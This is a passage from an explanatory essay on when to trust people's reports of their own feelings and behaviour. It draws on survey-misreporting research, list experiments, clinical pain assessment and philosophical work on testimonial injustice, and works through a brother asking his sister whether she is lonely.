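People may also hold back when they depend on the listener. *Assessment and Treatment of Pain in Hospitalized Children* (2024) describes a survey in which nurses from a hospital's own pain team interviewed patients and their carers. The researchers warn that patients may have understated their pain or dissatisfaction for fear of compromising their care, though the survey didn't test this. If the woman lived in a flat her brother owned, she might be similarly careful about what she told him.

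Bursztyn and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment on social pressure that randomly assigned people to a telephone or web interview about the 2019 local elections and checked their answers against official records. Overreporting of voting was 4.2 percent by telephone and 2.8 percent on the web. In both groups, only 0.3 percent said they had not voted when they had. Talking to a person therefore made people only slightly more likely to give the respectable answer.

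The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a 1975 paper, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus described asking some people whether they got headaches "frequently" and others whether they got them "occasionally", and if so, how often. The first group reported an average of 2.2 headaches a week and the second 0.7. If the brother asks, "You must get terribly lonely, don't you?", a yes is weak evidence of loneliness, but a no is stronger evidence against it than it would have been after a neutral question.

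Other evidence can weaken or remove a reason to doubt someone's word. If the woman depends on her brother for money but has said the same thing to a friend who wants nothing from her, her dependence on him matters much less.

### Admissions and denials

Researchers can rarely check reports of feelings, but they can check some reports of behaviour against records. Bursztyn and colleagues collected studies that compared each person's report with that person's record. People who had done something disreputable often denied it, while hardly anyone confessed to something they hadn't done. With respectable behaviour, such as voting, false claims were much more common than false denials.

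In the most extreme case, 85 percent of Ugandan businesses that evaded tax denied it. Only about 5 percent of the firms that admitted evading tax had not done so, which made an admission very good evidence of evasion. A denial was almost worthless as evidence of honesty, because even if every honest firm denied evasion, honest firms would be only about 1.2 times as likely as evaders to deny it (100 ÷ 85).

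Because loneliness carries a stigma, "I'm lonely" is probably better evidence than "I'm not lonely". But the difference may be far smaller than with tax, since people can't be prosecuted for being lonely. On less risky subjects, people are often accurate. Across five decades of Norwegian election surveys, people's answers about whether they had voted matched the official register 96 percent of the time.

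### Concealed preferences

The brother's best support might come from the economist Timur Kuran, who studies how people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he calls this *preference falsification*. It can be as harmless as praising a host's taste in furniture, but Kuran argues that it can also keep an unpopular government in power, because each opponent sees only other people's public support.

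A model Kuran published in 1991 shows how such support can collapse. In a group of ten citizens who dislike their government, one might be willing to protest alone, two might join once two others are protesting, and most of the rest might wait for three, four, five and so on. At first only one person protests. Then one of the two who were waiting for two others becomes slightly braver and joins after one. That makes two protesters, which brings out a third, then a fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting, although almost nobody's feelings about the government have changed. Kuran used the model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including many who took part.

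So what people say in public can be a poor guide to what they want, even for a whole population. But Kuran's argument depends on pressure to give a particular answer. If people around the woman think that living alone is sad, she is under pressure to say she would like company.

Political scientists try to measure concealment with *list experiments*. In one, described by Blair and colleagues, researchers in Kenya read people a list of things that might have happened to them during the 2007 election campaign, such as meeting a politician, and asked only how many had happened. A control group heard four harmless items. Another group heard the same four plus a fifth, voting for someone because they had been given money. The control group averaged 1.73 and the other group 1.96. The difference of 0.23 suggests that about 23 percent of voters had sold their votes, clearly more than had admitted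 it when asked directly.

The method protects people because it hides their individual answers. Someone who answers "three" may or may not have sold her vote. Only the eight people who answered "five" revealed that they had. For the same reason, the experiment can show that a group conceals something but not which members do.

Blair and colleagues combined 264 list experiments and compared the results with answers to direct questions. A positive number in the table means more people claimed something when asked directly than the list experiments indicated, and a negative number means fewer admitted it.

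| Subject | Average difference, in percentage points | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting an authoritarian regime | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |
| Opposing an authoritarian regime | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Having voted | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |

People concealed most where honesty could be dangerous. To the researchers' surprise, people seemed to admit racial and religious prejudice about as readily when asked directly as when asked indirectly. Across the 196 experiments in which researchers had expected people to hide something, the average difference was only about 4 points.

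A small gap between how many people feel something and how many say so can still mean that many of those who feel it are hiding it. Suppose 30 percent of people living alone are lonely, 22 percent say so, and nobody says so falsely. The gap is 8 points, and more than a quarter of the lonely people are hiding their loneliness (8 of 30). But a sister who tells her brother she isn't lonely is among the 78 percent who say they aren't, and only about one in ten of them is lonely (8 of 78).

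List experiments are also imprecise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need 28,000 participants to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. The estimate from Kenya could easily be off by 10 points either way. If some people hide a view that others exaggerate, the two errors can cancel out. The method also can't reveal what people hide from themselves.

Some of the apparent concealment may be miscounting. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two list experiments that researchers have checked against individual records, one on Ugandan taxes and one on voting, and both were less accurate than direct questions. In Uganda, about 18 percent of the apparent admissions were false, compared with 5 percent for direct questions, seemingly because the task confused people.

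### Pain

Doctors face the brother's problem every day. They can't feel a patient's pain, so they risk leaving someone in agony or giving strong drugs to someone who doesn't need them.

In 2020, after two years of discussion, the International Association for the Study of Pain revised its definition of pain for the first time since 1979 (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*). It now defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. A person can therefore be in pain without any injury a doctor can find. The old definition referred to experiences "described in terms of such damage", which seemed to leave out babies, animals and patients who cannot speak.

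Peter Singer and two other philosophers told the association that its old definition confused what pain is with how to tell whether someone is in pain. The brother likewise needs to distinguish his sister's loneliness from what she says about it.

In its 1979 notes to the definition, the association said that if people regard their experience as pain and report it as they would pain from an injury, others should accept it as pain. Its draft of the new notes said that a person's report should be "accepted as such and respected", but the final version says only "respected". Some public comments on this note were about people who misrepresent pain for gain. A doctor can respect a report she isn't sure of by examining the patient and treating him while she finds out more. The association also changed "subjective" to "personal" because many people worried that "subjective" would suggest the pain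 wasn't real.

Health professionals tend to rate pain lower than patients do, especially when it is severe. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* (2022), a study of 77 emergency patients, physicians gave a lower rating than the patient in 70 percent of cases and a higher one in 17 percent. The averages were closer than this suggests, at 6.3 for physicians and 7.0 for patients. *Nurses’ Assessments Versus Patients’ Self-Assessments of Postoperative Pain* (2023), however, found no significant difference between nurses' and patients' ratings.

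*Clinician-reported Gloucester Comfort Scale scores underestimate patient discomfort and pain during colonoscopy* (2025) compared clinicians' scores with patients' own pain ratings for 243 patients. The clinicians' scores matched the patients' ratings in 55 percent of cases, were lower in 29 percent and were higher in 16 percent. They were too low for 54 of the 60 patients who reported moderate or severe pain.

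That last figure is partly what we should expect from any two imperfect ratings. If we pick out the patients who gave the highest scores, someone else will tend to score them lower and score the remaining patients higher. Clinicians did this with the other 183 patients, scoring 17 too low and at least 33 too high. Still, they scored too low more often than too high overall, and their mistakes were concentrated among the patients who most needed help.

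All these studies treat the patient's rating as correct, but patients do misreport pain, and not always by exaggerating. In *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting* (2021), some people said they gave low ratings because they thought they tolerated pain better than others, or because the pain had eased by the time they saw a doctor. One under-reported pain because they felt the doctor knew better or wouldn't believe the truth. A doctor who assumed this patient was exaggerating would have underestimated the pain even more.

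Patients' ratings deserve trust if they are better than the alternatives, even if they are sometimes wrong. The alternatives here are a clinician's impression or a brain scan, which Raja and colleagues say cannot replace what a person reports. A clinician can still have reason to doubt a patient's rating, for example if the patient has collected the same prescription from three hospitals.

### Disbelief as an injustice

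Some patients may have a harder time getting doctors to believe them. *Sex Disparities in Opioid Prescription and Administration on a Hospital Medicine Service* (2024) cites research in which clinicians tended to underestimate women's pain and people thought women were more likely than men to exaggerate it.

Differences in treatment are harder to interpret. In *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing of Prehospital and Emergency Department Pain* (2025), women in an emergency department waited a median of 76 minutes for pain medication, while men waited 57. After the researchers adjusted for pain score, urgency and how patients had arrived, women still waited 13 percent longer. But the difference was only 5 percent among older adults, and there was no clear difference among younger adults. Older patients of both sexes waited longer, so much of the 13 percent may be because a larger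 share of the women were older. A delay also doesn't show that anyone disbelieved them. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* (2026) notes that some studies find no difference between the sexes, or even find that women receive more pain relief.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes *testimonial injustice*, in which a listener gives a speaker too little credit because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. One of her examples comes from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father tells her that "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". His disbelief lets a murderer go free, and Fricker thinks it also wrongs Marge as someone capable of knowing things.

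Fricker does not count an honest mistake as an injustice. If a listener disbelieves a speaker because he has good evidence that she is unreliable, and she happens to be telling the truth, he has only been unlucky. Fricker advises listeners who suspect themselves of prejudice to give the speaker more credit than they are inclined to.

The earlier calculation shows how much such a prejudice can matter. If the same figures held for severe pain, a patient who reported it would have a 66 percent chance of having it. If the doctor wrongly believes that 60 percent of women without severe pain would claim to have it, he will put the chance at 39 percent for a woman who reports it, and he may think he is just being careful with the evidence.

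Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even when the evidence seems to support it. She and Mark Schroeder give the example of a recovering alcoholic who gets through a reception without drinking. A guest spills wine on his sleeve, and when he gets home, his wife smells it and concludes that he has started drinking again. Her evidence is quite good, but he has reason to feel wronged. On their view, the belief itself wrongs him, even if she never says or does anything about it. Basu concludes that when a belief could wrong someone, we need more evidence before we hold it.

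Many philosophers reply that only evidence should govern belief. The husband is no less likely to have been drinking just because his wife's belief would hurt him. If she ignored the smell for his sake, she might miss a relapse. On this view, morality applies to what she does next, such as whether she accuses him or asks him about it. Georgi Gardiner adds that when a belief seems to wrong someone, the believer has usually also overlooked evidence or jumped to a conclusion.

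The reply seems right about probabilities. If the evidence supports a 40 percent chance that the sister is lonely, her brother's affection for her shouldn't change the figure. But Basu's argument is stronger against his treating the matter as settled. He can think there is a 40 percent chance that she is lonely without believing that she is, and what he owes her may affect how much more he should learn before deciding. Both sides would object if he ignored what she has told him, because it is evidence and he owes it to her to listen.

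### Asking in a better way

Bursztyn and colleagues recommend choosing a way of asking that suits the person's reason for misreporting. If she fears punishment or losing money, she needs strong anonymity. If she worries about what others will think, she needs privacy. If the truth would embarrass her even in private, it may help to ask about people in general first, or to word the question so that no answer sounds shameful.

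Complicated methods can backfire. In one version of the *randomised response* method, people privately flip a coin, then answer truthfully if it lands heads and say yes regardless if it lands tails. If 20 of 100 people say no, researchers infer that those 20 were among the about 50 who got heads, and that the other 30, or 60 percent, truthfully said yes. Nobody can tell whether a particular person said yes because it was true or because the coin landed tails. But in one set of experiments, more than 79 percent of participants said they had completely understood the instructions, while fewer than 23 percent trusted the method to keep their answers secret. Elaborate precautions can also make a question seem more sensitive than people had thought.

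Simpler changes often work better. Blair and colleagues suggest letting people fill in a ballot, answer on a screen or listen to the questions through headphones, so that the interviewer and others in the room can't tell what they answered. Unlike list experiments, these methods don't make the results less precise.

The brother can't be anonymous, but he can make it easier for his sister to be honest. He could promise not to argue, whatever she says, and keep that promise. He could also accept that she may find it easier to talk to a friend who doesn't mind where she lives.

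He should ask about her feelings and her preference separately, because "Wouldn't you be happier with somebody?" combines the two and suggests an answer. "How have your evenings been this week?" is a better way to ask about loneliness. To learn what she prefers, he could describe a specific arrangement, such as her friend taking the spare room for six months from January, and ask what she would like and dislike about it. A gentle opening such as "Lots of people get lonely in winter" might make it easier for her to admit she is lonely, but it might also suggest that he expects her to. He could ask without it on another day and see whether her answer is the same.
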